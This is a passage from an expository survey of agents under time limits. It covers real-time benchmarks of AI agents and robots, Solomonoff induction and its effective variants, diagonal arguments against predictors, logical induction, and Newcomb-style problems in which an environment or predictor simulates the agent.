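The observation rate is another limitation. The simulation updates animations 60 times per second, but the model sees only one frame per second, so an enemy can change direction between two observations. This can also happen when the simulation pauses while the model thinks, because the environment still advances by one second after each action. Some of the failures that remain with pausing may therefore come from observing too rarely.

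The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to identify why agents failed when the environment ran in real time. Of the 2,326 failed attempts to which it assigned a cause, it attributed 41 percent to timing: 19 percent to reasoning for too long, 13 percent to acting when the agent should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 9 percent to losing track of a change. Another 21 percent were unfinished attempts, some because the provider's service was slow. This breakdown is only a rough guide because GPT-6 Astra was also one of the tested models.

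### People at the same tasks

Twenty-seven people also took part, and five of them attempted each task. People succeeded in 72 percent of their attempts at the games, against 31.7 percent for the best agent. On the web tasks they succeeded in 7.3 percent, against 52.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

*Realtime-Bench* attributes the agents' lead on the web to their knowledge and how quickly they interpret detailed instructions. That is plausible, although the human participants had unlimited time to read the instructions before the clock started. The agents also received a list of usable page elements, which helps on websites, while people watched continuous motion, which helps in games.

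### More reasoning and later actions

The stopping rule from the previous section predicts that further thinking helps in a paused environment and eventually hurts in one that keeps running. On the paused clock, higher reasoning effort raised the scores of all six models. On the token clock, it lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash but raised Kimi K3's from 24 to 36 percent. On the wall clock, nine models ran at both effort settings. Averaged over three runs, six did worse at high effort, and the other three improved by less than 1.5 percentage points.

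Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, found a similar pattern in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios, and messages and other events keep arriving while the model generates its response. In one scenario the agent asks colleagues who is ordering a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. A checker compares every action that changes something with a solution written by people, including its timing. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed these percentages of two kinds of scenario:

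| Reasoning effort | Long sequences of actions | Tasks with time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| High | 69.2 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score, 42.1 percent, but completed none of the timed tasks. This result illustrates Russell and Subramanian's distinction between computing the right answer and giving it at the right time. When Froger and colleagues removed the time taken to generate responses, GPT-5's score on the timed tasks rose from 0.0 to 34.4 percent and that of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent, so both models still failed most of these tasks.

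The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. Their scores also depend on the companies that served them, because rate limits and server failures can make an agent late. The test program allowed only one action at a time, so agents could not fully complete some scenarios that required several actions in a narrow window.

Both benchmarks broadly support the prediction, but neither tests the stopping rule, because the rule applies to each decision and an effort setting applies to a whole task. A model that thought briefly in urgent moments and longer in quiet ones might do better than one with any fixed setting, as agents that learned how long to think did in Pac-Man and Tetris.

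### Reasoning that has no answer ready

An agent can adapt its thinking time more easily if it can stop at any moment and still have an answer. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* that current reasoning models often cannot do this. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym contains three games: crossing a busy road, Snake, and cooking with a partner. Each game advances one step whenever the agent has generated a fixed number of tokens. If the agent has no action ready, it continues in the same direction or, in the cooking game, stands still.

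Wen and colleagues compared three designs, using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek V3, which answers briefly at every step. The planning agent uses DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, often over several steps, and then carries out a series of moves. The third design, AgileThinker, runs both at once. R1 keeps planning, while V3 chooses each move from the latest state and whatever R1 has written so far. Each agent played every game 32 times per setting. Averaged over the three games at medium difficulty, with 1 as the best possible score, the results were:

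| Tokens per environment step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent fails under time pressure because it carries out plans for a state that has passed. The reactive agent always acts in time, but its score falls from 0.89 in the easy versions of the games to 0.15 in the hard ones.

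Wen and colleagues also tried to make R1 act on time by cutting off its reasoning at a token limit. Its average score was then 0.01, because it usually produced no usable action unless it had finished reasoning on its own. R1's reasoning is therefore not an anytime algorithm in Dean and Boddy's sense. AgileThinker partly compensates for this by using its second model to turn unfinished reasoning into a move. This resembles Riemer and colleagues' proposal to have a second, faster model supply the default action. Running two models takes more computation, but AgileThinker still beat both single-model agents in every game when its two models had to share limited capacity.

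The time pressure in these games is mild by human standards. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so 8,000 tokens take more than six minutes. When Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison in wall-clock time, the snake moved one cell every six minutes, and AgileThinker again came first in all three games. They found that running time was almost exactly linear in the number of tokens, which supports using a token clock for long responses. The support is weaker for short responses, where reading the input and crossing the network take up a larger share of the delay. They also warn against using their scores to compare different model families, because they divide text into tokens differently.

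### Giving up accuracy for speed

An agent can also act sooner by accepting worse decisions. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in high-frequency trading and the fighting game Street Fighter, which were chosen because they directly reward faster responses. It found that giving up some quality for lower latency can improve results considerably, and that the best balance differs between tasks. The paper's method raised the win rate in Street Fighter by up to 80 percent and the daily yield in trading by up to 26.52 percent.

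*StreamDecisionBench* (2026), which tests decisions about a changing stream of text, shows that such gains can disappear when a faster model becomes less accurate. Two models, Terra and Luna, each responded about a second faster without reasoning. Terra still answered 81.9 percent correctly without a time limit, and its timed score rose to 55.5 percent. Luna's untimed accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points, and its timed score dropped to 30.9 percent.

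The same benchmark includes Jev, a model that makes decisions quickly without writing free text. Jev's timed score was 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's at low effort, although its untimed accuracy was 37.5 points lower. In *Realtime-Bench*, Jev responded in under half a second but completed only 12 percent of tasks. Jev cannot process images, so it attempted only the web tasks, and the games seem to have been counted as failures. On the web tasks alone, its completion rate would be about 20 percent, still far below Astra's 52 percent. Which agent is better therefore depends on the environment, as bounded optimality implies.

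### Freezing a robot's world and replaying the delay

Measuring time by the wall clock is more complicated with a robot simulator, because the simulator itself may run slower than real time. If it ran alongside the model, the result would depend on how fast the computer renders images. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *RoboClock* with a method they call block-and-replay.

1. The simulator saves its state at the moment of observation and stops.
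2. The model computes its next actions, and the benchmark measures how long this takes.
3. The simulator restores the saved state and runs for the measured time under the robot's previous commands.
4. The new actions take effect.

If the observation comes at $t_{\text{obs}}$, the model takes $L$ seconds and the robot's controls add a fixed delay $\delta$, the new actions start at

$$t_{\text{act}} = t_{\text{obs}} + L + \delta,$$

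rounded up to the next control step. The benchmark has 60 tasks, such as pressing an emergency stop within three seconds of a fault warning or closing a valve when a liquid turns pale pink. Each agent attempted every task ten times at the easiest level. The following percentages of attempts achieved the goal within the time limits.

| Agent | Without latency | With latency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0 | 3.0 |
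| Gemini 4 Argon | 18.2 | 8.2 |
| π0.5, after training on similar tasks | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| OpenWAM-α, after training on similar tasks | 10.0 | 3.8 |

The first two are general models that control the robot through a set of tools. The other two produce movements directly, and OpenWAM-α also predicts how the scene will change. The tasks are feasible, since people controlling the robot remotely met all the requirements in 96 percent of attempts.

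π0.5 needs about 4 milliseconds of computation for each action step, which lasts 40 milliseconds, and it keeps four fifths of its success when latency counts. OpenWAM-α needs 51 milliseconds, longer than the step itself, and keeps less than two fifths. But π0.5 completed none of the 15 tasks that Zhao and colleagues had left out of its training, so its speed comes with little ability to generalise.

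Zhao and colleagues also isolated the effect of the speed ratio by changing only the assumed speed of token generation. GPT-6 Astra's success rose from 5.7 percent at 35 tokens per second to 18.0 percent at 3,000, with little gain beyond 1,000. This is good evidence that latency causes most of Astra's loss. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, stayed near zero at every speed because it could rarely do the tasks even without delay.

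Astra scored 3.0 percent with its real service, lower than at the slowest assumed speed, probably because a real delay includes more than token generation. The score would change with faster servers. The robot finishes each set of actions before the model starts on the next, so the method does not measure any gain from staggered inference, which overlaps the two. Zhao and colleagues add that transfer to physical robots still needs to be validated, since the simulation simplifies some processes and shortens some durations.

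### Learning while the clock runs

These losses may partly reflect how models learn, since most of their training takes place in environments that pause while the model reasons. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* tests this with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. Versions trained with the game paused lost at least 97 percent of their reward when a token clock advanced the game every 50 tokens.

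Training the model in the running game recovered much of the lost performance, raising its Snake score at 50 tokens per step from 0.02 to 0.55. The score rose to 0.60 when the model was shown new observations while still reasoning, and to 0.85 when training started with a slow game and gradually sped it up. The full method scored 0.60 on a type of Snake task absent from training. The model could therefore learn to fit its reasoning to the time available, at least in simple games that resemble its training.

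A robot trained on timed examples can also learn to act at fixed times instead of tracking how much time has passed. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on laboratory demonstrations, with the elapsed time written into each instruction, and then made events happen later than in training. Success fell from 50 to 10.5 percent, and in two thirds of the attempts the robot responded before the event happened. In another task, the robot had learned to lift a film out of a chemical bath after 12 seconds. When instructed to wait 15 seconds instead, it still lifted the film after about 12, even though it was given the elapsed time.

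## Predicting an environment that computes more than the agent

The machine in the introduction, which factors large numbers, is hard to predict because it computes so much between printouts, not because it changes quickly. Sequence prediction is a simple form of this problem, in which a learner sees bits one at a time and gives a probability for the next one.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting a stream of bits. The learner treats every program as a possible source of the stream and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. It drops any program whose output contradicts the bits seen so far. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight on programs that print 1 next. AIXI predicts its percepts the same way.

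Suppose two programs fit the observed bits 0101. One is 5 bits long and repeats 01 forever, and the other is 8 bits long and prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the learner expects a 0 next with probability 8/9.

If the true program has 100 bits, a learner that always guesses the likelier bit makes at most 100 mistakes. Whenever it is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were also wrong, and it drops them. The weights add up to at most 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another, and the true program always keeps its weight of $2^{-100}$, so the total can halve at most 100 times. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives a similar bound for sources that are partly random. Neither bound depends on how long the true program takes to run.

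However, no computer can carry out the method. Before each prediction the learner needs the next bit of every remaining program, and some programs never print another bit. No algorithm can determine in general which programs these are. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may be slow or stuck, so the learner may wait forever if it keeps waiting, or drop the true program if it gives up.

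### A learner that suspends slow programs

The generator time function of a program $p$ describes how slow it is:

$$G_p(n) = \text{the number of steps } p \text{ takes to print its first } n \text{ bits.}$$

If $p$ never prints $n$ bits, $G_p(n)$ is infinite. A program that prints one bit every three steps has $G_p(n) = 3n$. If the first bit takes two steps and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before, $G_p(n) = 2^{n+1} - 2$.

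A learner with an upper bound on $G_p$ could tell whether $p$ is slow or stuck. It could run $p$ for that many steps and drop it if the bits had not appeared. Zimmermann and Cremers describe a learner that finds such bounds by proving theorems. It starts from a fixed set of axioms, $\Sigma$, and looks for proofs that particular functions are total, meaning that computing them always finishes. After the $n$th bit arrives, it goes through five steps.

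1. It derives one more theorem from the axioms.
2. It takes every function it has proved total so far, computes their values at $n$, and uses the largest value as a time limit $g(n)$.
3. It runs every program of at most $n$ bits until the program has printed $n$ bits or taken $g(n)$ steps.
4. It discards programs that printed a wrong bit. It suspends programs that ran out of time, which sets their weight to zero until they catch up under a later limit.
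5. It gives each remaining program the weight $2^{-(\ell + s)}$, where $s$ is the number of times the program has returned from suspension. It then scales the weights so that they add up to 1 and makes its prediction.

The proofs guarantee that the second step always ends. The number $s$ halves a program's weight at every return, so a program that keeps falling behind and catching up loses its influence.

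### The generator-predictor theorem

Zimmermann and Cremers prove that this learner eventually predicts a stream correctly if two conditions hold for some function $f$ and some program $p$ that prints the stream:

$$\Sigma \text{ proves that } f \text{ is total, and } f(n) \geq G_p(n) \text{ for all large enough } n.$$

"Eventually predicts" means that for any margin $\varepsilon$ there is a point after which the learner gives the true continuation a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, however many bits ahead it predicts. The proof has three steps.

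1. Once the learner has proved $f$ total and $f$ has overtaken $G_p$, the time limit is always long enough for $p$. The learner never suspends $p$ again, and it never discards $p$, because all of its bits are right. The weight of $p$ before scaling therefore stays at a fixed positive value.
2. A rival program may print a wrong bit, fall silent for good, or keep returning from suspension. In each case its weight goes to zero. New rivals join at every step, but they are ever longer, and the combined weight of all programs above a given length shrinks towards zero as that length grows. The total weight of the rivals therefore goes to zero as well.
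3. After scaling, the programs that print the right stream in time hold a share of the weight that approaches 1.

Stronger axioms make a stronger learner. A weak system called RCA₀ proves totality for exactly the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. These include $n^2$ and $2^n$, but not the Ackermann function, which grows faster than all of them. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves the Ackermann function total, but not the Goodstein function, which grows faster still. RCA₀ is strong enough for the factoring machine, because trying every possible divisor of a number with $n$ digits takes at most about $10^n$ divisions, and $10^n$ is primitive recursive.

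### Synchrony and clock signals

The learner needs strong axioms only if the environment may take extremely long over a bit. Zimmermann and Cremers turn to the case where neither side waits for the other, as in the shared-step model. They call a stream synchronous if

$$\limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{G_p(n)}{n} < \infty$$

for at least one program $p$ that prints it. In words, the average number of steps per observed bit stays below some constant $c$.

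In that case $G_p(n) \leq cn$, and $cn \leq n^2$ once $n \geq c$. The single function $n^2$ therefore eventually bounds every synchronous stream, whatever its constant, and the learner only has to prove that $n^2$ is total. This is easy to prove in RCA₀, so Zimmermann and Cremers call the learner based on RCA₀ "a perfect learning system in a synchronous world".

They also show how to make any computable stream synchronous by adding clock signals. The code writes an output bit 0 as 10, an output bit 1 as 11, and a tick of the clock as 00. A set of slides by Zimmermann and Cremers, *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective*, contains this example:

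| Pair | 10 | 00 | 00 | 10 | 11 | 00 | 10 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | bit 0 | tick | tick | bit 0 | bit 1 | tick | bit 0 | bit 0 |

Suppose the clock ticks every 1,000 steps of the generating program. The learner can tell that the second output bit came between 1,000 and 3,000 steps after the first, and that the third came less than 1,000 steps after the second. Without the ticks, it would see only 00100. Since a new pair appears at least every 1,000 steps, the number of steps per observed bit stays bounded.

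The program whose bits each take twice as long as the last, for example, needs about 2.1 billion steps to produce its first 30 bits. Without ticks, the learner's limit of $n^2$ has reached only 900 steps by then. With ticks, the learner has seen about 4.3 million coded bits, and its limit has risen to about 18 trillion steps. The learner can thus use the clock to track how long the environment has been computing, and the ticks also give it more rounds to compute in.

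A program that gets stuck no longer blocks the learner either, because its coded stream continues with ticks forever. The learner still cannot tell whether the program is stuck, and only becomes more confident that the next pair will be another tick.

The ticks have to follow the generating program's steps, or at least keep a regular relation to them. If the environment's speed varied at random, as on a busy processor, the number of ticks between two output bits would be random too. The theorem covers only deterministic streams, and Zimmermann and Cremers leave random ones to future work.

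### Whether the learner keeps pace

Synchrony limits the environment's work per bit but not the learner's. At step 40 the learner may have to run about 2.2 trillion programs for up to 1,600 steps each, even if its time limit is only $n^2$. At a billion steps per second, this would take up to 41 days, but if the environment produces one bit per second, the learner has only a second to make its prediction. The learner therefore still needs an environment that waits for each prediction. Zimmermann and Cremers indirectly acknowledge the amount of computation required when they say research on synchronous streams can now turn to efficiency.

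Learning more slowly does not solve this. If the learner tried only $n$ programs at step $n$, running each for $n^2$ steps, its work per bit would be $n^3$, which still outgrows any constant.

The theorem also gives no bound on how long the predictions take to become good. If the environment performs a billion steps per bit, $n^2$ overtakes its generator time function only at the billionth bit, which takes about 32 years to reach at one bit per second. Until then, the learner may keep suspending the true program unless it has proved some faster-growing function total.

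A plausible environment can also fail to be synchronous simply because it grows, although Zimmermann and Cremers consider synchrony natural unless the environment is malicious. Suppose a pattern in a cellular automaton spreads by one cell in every direction at each step, and an observer reads one bit per step from a cell in the middle. Starting from a single cell, the pattern covers 40,401 cells after 100 steps and 160,801 after 200. The automaton updates them all at once, but $G_p$ counts the steps of a single Turing machine, which has to update them one after another. Unless there is a shortcut, the machine's work per bit grows without limit. Zimmermann and Cremers note that the choice of reference machine may matter for models such as cellular automata on infinite grids. In this example, the learner based on RCA₀ would still succeed eventually, because there is a provable bound on how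 fast the work grows.

In all these cases the learner succeeds by running the true program along with a vast number of other candidates. This takes more computation than the environment uses, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that must compute less than its environment.

### The diagonal argument

An environment that can run the agent can make every one of its predictions wrong. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, constructs a stream for any computable predictor $p$ that always guesses 0 or 1:

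$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n).$$

Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. The counts are now tied, so it guesses 0 and the third bit is 1. The stream continues 101010..., and the predictor is wrong every time. A predictor that recognised alternating bits would soon be right every time on this stream, but it would fail on a stream built to contradict its own guesses.

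Guessing at random helps the predictor only partly. The environment can simulate the predictor to estimate the probability of each guess, then print the less likely bit, which holds the predictor's success rate to about one half at best.

To produce such a stream, the environment needs the predictor's program and a way to reverse one bit, so the stream's shortest program is at most slightly longer than the predictor's. Legg concludes that a predictor that can learn every stream that a program of up to $n$ bits can produce must itself be at least about $n$ bits long.

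Predictors of about $n$ bits with this ability exist. Legg's version stores the number $h$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. For each prediction, it runs all these programs in parallel until $h$ of them have printed enough bits, so in the long run it never waits for a stuck program. Obtaining $h$ is difficult because no algorithm can compute it for every $n$. Legg and colleagues add that for large $n$, no proof can establish that any particular predictor has this ability. They estimate that this limit on proof begins at an $n$ of around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and machine.

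The environment's computing time is as modest as its program. Legg observes that the argument still works when one counts time, because reversing a bit takes almost none. If the agent takes a million steps to make a prediction, the environment needs about a million steps to run a copy of the agent, plus some overhead for the simulation and the reversal. The environment therefore only has to be slightly faster than the agent or have slightly more time.

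The learner of Zimmermann and Cremers can learn to predict every synchronous stream without contradicting Legg. Some stream defeats their learner too, but it is not synchronous, because the environment has to run the learner to produce it, and the learner's work per bit grows extremely fast. Ticks do not help the environment, because the learner predicts them too. The environment has to print each pair while it is still calculating the learner's guess about that pair. The learner is protected because it may compute for much longer per bit than the environment. It would lose this protection if a clock limited both sides equally.

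Orseau and Ring describe an environment that needs even less computation to defeat an agent, because it only has to recognise the agent, not run it. For any agent whose code is part of the environment, they define an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. It follows that no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

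| Environment's method | What it needs | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|
| Run a copy and do the opposite | The agent's program and inputs | As many steps as the agent takes, plus overhead |
| Read the agent's guess and do the opposite | The guess, before the bit is due | A few steps |
| Recognise the agent and withhold reward | The agent's program | One comparison of its code |

Comparing code takes little computation, but a programmer could easily evade it before the start by adding a useless instruction, which makes the agent a different program with the same behaviour. Running a copy defeats every program that makes the same guesses.

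These arguments rule out a predictor that works in every environment, but they do not show that typical environments are unpredictable. Each hostile stream is built to defeat one particular predictor, and for every computable stream, some predictor about as simple as the stream predicts it correctly. The risk of meeting a hostile stream is greatest when something in the environment has access to the agent's program and a reason to use it, as other agents might.

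### Logical induction

An agent that cannot run a slow computation may still notice patterns in the results of similar ones. To use these patterns, it must assign probabilities to facts that it could in principle work out. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for such uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

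*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner as a market that opens once a day. For each mathematical statement, the market sells a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow deductive process outputs more proved statements each day. Traders can buy and sell at the market's prices using any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the program's running time on day $n$ is at most some fixed power of $n$.

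A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents on each share once the proof appears, and can continue forever. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for a logical inductor, which is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Each day the algorithm combines the strategies of a growing number of traders, with a budget for each, and searches for prices at which the combination gains almost nothing.

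The criterion lets the market's beliefs run ahead of the computations they describe. Suppose a slow program gives an output for every number $n$, and the output is always 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. Let $\phi_n$ be the statement that the output for $n$ is 0, 1 or 2. Each $\phi_n$ is quick to write down, but suppose the deductive process can confirm it only by running the program, which takes until day $f(n)$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

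$$P_n(\phi_n) \to 1,$$

where $P_n$ is the price on day $n$. If $f(n) = 2^n$ and the market has learned the pattern by day 30, it is nearly certain of $\phi_{30}$ on that day, more than a billion days before the run ends.

The proof uses a trader who waits until the price falls below $1 - \varepsilon$, buys a share, holds it until the program has finished, and then repeats. If the price dropped that low infinitely often, the trader would gain at least $\varepsilon$ each time and exploit the market.

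If the results have no pattern that a trader could use, a logical inductor's probabilities approach the frequencies of those results. For example, it assigns a probability of about 10 percent to a distant digit of π being 7, if no efficient method predicts such digits. Similarly, it might be unable to predict a large prime factor found by the factoring machine, but it could learn that the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, and how often each occurs.

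Logical inductors can also make predictions about programs that run for a long time or never stop. Given an efficiently generated list of programs that all eventually stop, a logical inductor learns to assign high probability to each one stopping, however long it runs. For a list of programs that never stop, it learns to assign low probability to the $n$th stopping within $f(n)$ steps, for any computable function $f$, though it may never become certain that they run forever. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that logical inductors can also learn general patterns in observations, given enough computing time, as Solomonoff induction does.

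The diagonal argument also applies to logical inductors. Suppose a statement is true exactly if its own price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. A confident price in either direction would be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such statements converge to 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 50 cents they will fall on. Although the market cannot predict these statements better than a coin toss, its prices eventually reflect that uncertainty.

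### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem concerns infinite lists of statements. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if its price for the $n$th statement is close to the right value on every day $n$ after some day $N$, but they put no limit on $N$, so the theorem doesn't show how soon the prices become accurate. They also prove that no computable function can give, for every provable statement, a day after which its price stays close to 1. Such a function could be used to decide which statements are provable, which no algorithm can do. An agent therefore has no general way to tell whether its belief about a particular computation is already reliable.

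Learning can be slow partly because results arrive late. If the $n$th run finishes on day $2^n$, only 19 runs have finished by day one million. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) study a simpler model of this problem in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. A forecaster predicts the first coin toss once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and learns the result of each toss only after making all its predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50 percent, which loses 0.25 points per prediction under squared error. After four tosses and 1,111 predictions, a forecaster who always says 50 percent has lost about 278 points. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has lost at most 111 points if the fourth toss was heads, even if the first three were tails. Total scores can therefore repeatedly make the gambler look better than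 the best possible forecaster.

Their algorithm avoids the problem by counting a prediction only if the result of the previously counted one was already known. The gambler then gets one score per toss and falls behind. But only four of the 1,111 predictions now count, so learning takes far longer. The algorithm converges on the best forecaster if that forecaster is among those it compares, but the researchers write that to call their time bounds weak "is an understatement".

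Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as theoretically interesting but impractical. Their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and has no way to choose which computations to run, so it cannot concentrate on the one whose result an agent needs next.

The lead over slow computations is also measured in days, and a day in this model is a round with no fixed duration. The traders' strategies must be efficient, but the market may take any amount of time to set its prices, and the algorithm's running time depends on details that the definition leaves open. If calculating the prices for day 30 takes longer than running the slow program on the number 30, the market's prediction arrives after the program's result, even though it is a billion days early by the market's count.

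## Environments that can work out the agent's decision

In the diagonal argument, an environment runs a copy of the agent to make all the agent's predictions wrong. An environment can also use such a copy to work out the agent's decision before the agent reaches it, and prepare for it.

Suppose a decision takes the agent 1,000 steps of one millisecond each. A machine in the environment has the agent's program and inputs, and runs the program 50 times faster than the agent does. The machine reaches the decision after 20 milliseconds, so the environment has 980 milliseconds to change what the decision will lead to before the agent reaches it. A machine with half the agent's speed could also finish first if it had a head start of more than one second. Both predictions require that the agent is deterministic or that the machine has access to the random bits the agent uses.

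### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known example, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in box B if it predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if it predicted two-boxing.

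| Agent's choice | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause, and the choice cannot change what is already in the box, so it recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them, and recommends one-boxing. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, one-boxers receive $1,000,000 × $p$ on average and two-boxers receive $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − $p$). One-boxers do better whenever $p$ is above 0.5005.

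If the predictor runs the agent's program without error, the program determines both the row and the column. The only possible outcomes are then $1,000,000 for a program that one-boxes and $1,000 for a program that two-boxes.

The predictor fills the box before the agent decides, but after the copy has decided. According to *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, an agent, or at least its decision algorithm, can run at several points in time. Each run can affect whatever comes after it, including events before a later run, but no run can affect anything before the earliest one. In the example above, the earliest run ends after 20 milliseconds, so the decision can affect a box that the predictor fills after 30.

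In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor has to run a copy of the person it predicts. He imagines a person who counts the letters in a few childhood memories, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this choice, a predictor must be able to foresee anything else about the person, so its simulation amounts to a copy. The person then cannot know whether they are the original or the copy.

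This uncertainty gives even a causal reasoner a motive to one-box. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it is the copy or the original, and cares only about how much the original receives. If it is the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If it is the original, one-boxing costs $1,000. The expected gain is therefore $499,500. However, this reasoning applies only if the predictor runs a copy, and a predictor can work out what some programs will do without running them.

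### Agent Simulates Predictor

Suppose the speeds are reversed, so that the predictor can perform a million steps and the agent a billion. The agent has time to run the predictor's program, but the predictor cannot run the agent's and can only reason about it in general terms. This problem is called Agent Simulates Predictor, and *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits it to Gary Drescher.

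1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out whether box B is full.
2. The prediction is now a known fact, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor cannot follow the agent's billion steps, but it can see from the structure of the program that the agent will take both boxes. It leaves box B empty.

The agent receives $1,000. A slower agent that could not run the predictor, and reasoned that the predictor would probably foresee its choice, could have received $1,000,000, so the extra computing power has cost the agent $999,000.

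The same essay gives a formal version in which the agent and predictor both search for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, and so on downwards, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. In each case the essay considers, one side uses Peano arithmetic and can search proofs of any length, while the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but can only search proofs up to length $N$. ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true.

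| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to length $N$ | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to length $N$ | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | Two-boxing | $1,000 |

In the first case, ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that one-boxing leads to a full box. It finds no proof that either choice yields $1,001,000, so it one-boxes, and the predictor finds a proof of this and fills the box.

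In the second case, the agent can trace the predictor's whole calculation. If the predictor had filled the box, the agent would prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and would two-box. If the predictor had left it empty, the agent would prove that two-boxing pays $1,000, and would find no proof that another action pays more. The agent two-boxes either way, and ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

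Tracing a calculation by proof is slow. According to a comment on the essay, the obvious proof includes the machine's whole tape after every step, and after $t$ steps the tape can hold about $t$ symbols. The proof therefore needs on the order of $t^2$ symbols, or about a trillion for a predictor that runs for a million steps. An agent that worked this way would need to be far more than a thousand times faster than the predictor.

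### Replies to the problem

One reply is that the agent does nothing wrong. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends two-boxing in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent sees the contents before it chooses. An agent that has run the predictor is in the same position. Schwarz accepts that most one-boxers leave with $1 million and most two-boxers with $1,000, but he denies that this shows who chose rationally. On his view, two-boxers do worse because the predictor rewards irrationality.

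Another commenter on the formal version argues that the agent in the second case may be right to two-box, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no assurance that the predictor's proofs are correct. The commenter is still troubled that the agent proves that one-boxing would pay $0 and does not prove that it would pay $1,000,000. The agent bases its estimate of one-boxing on its knowledge that the box is empty, but the box is empty only because the predictor foresaw that the agent would not one-box.

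The agent can instead keep its computing power but decide before using it. If the agent one-boxes after a short argument that the predictor can follow, the predictor fills the box. The agent could still run the predictor afterwards, as long as the result did not change its decision. It is hard to say in general how early an agent should decide, because an agent that decides too soon may not yet understand the problem it faces.

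An agent that met many such predictors could also learn to one-box from experience, since it would receive $1 million when it one-boxed and $1,000 when it two-boxed. It would have to try both actions and judge them by their results, whereas the agent in the proof version decides once and never observes what one-boxing pays.

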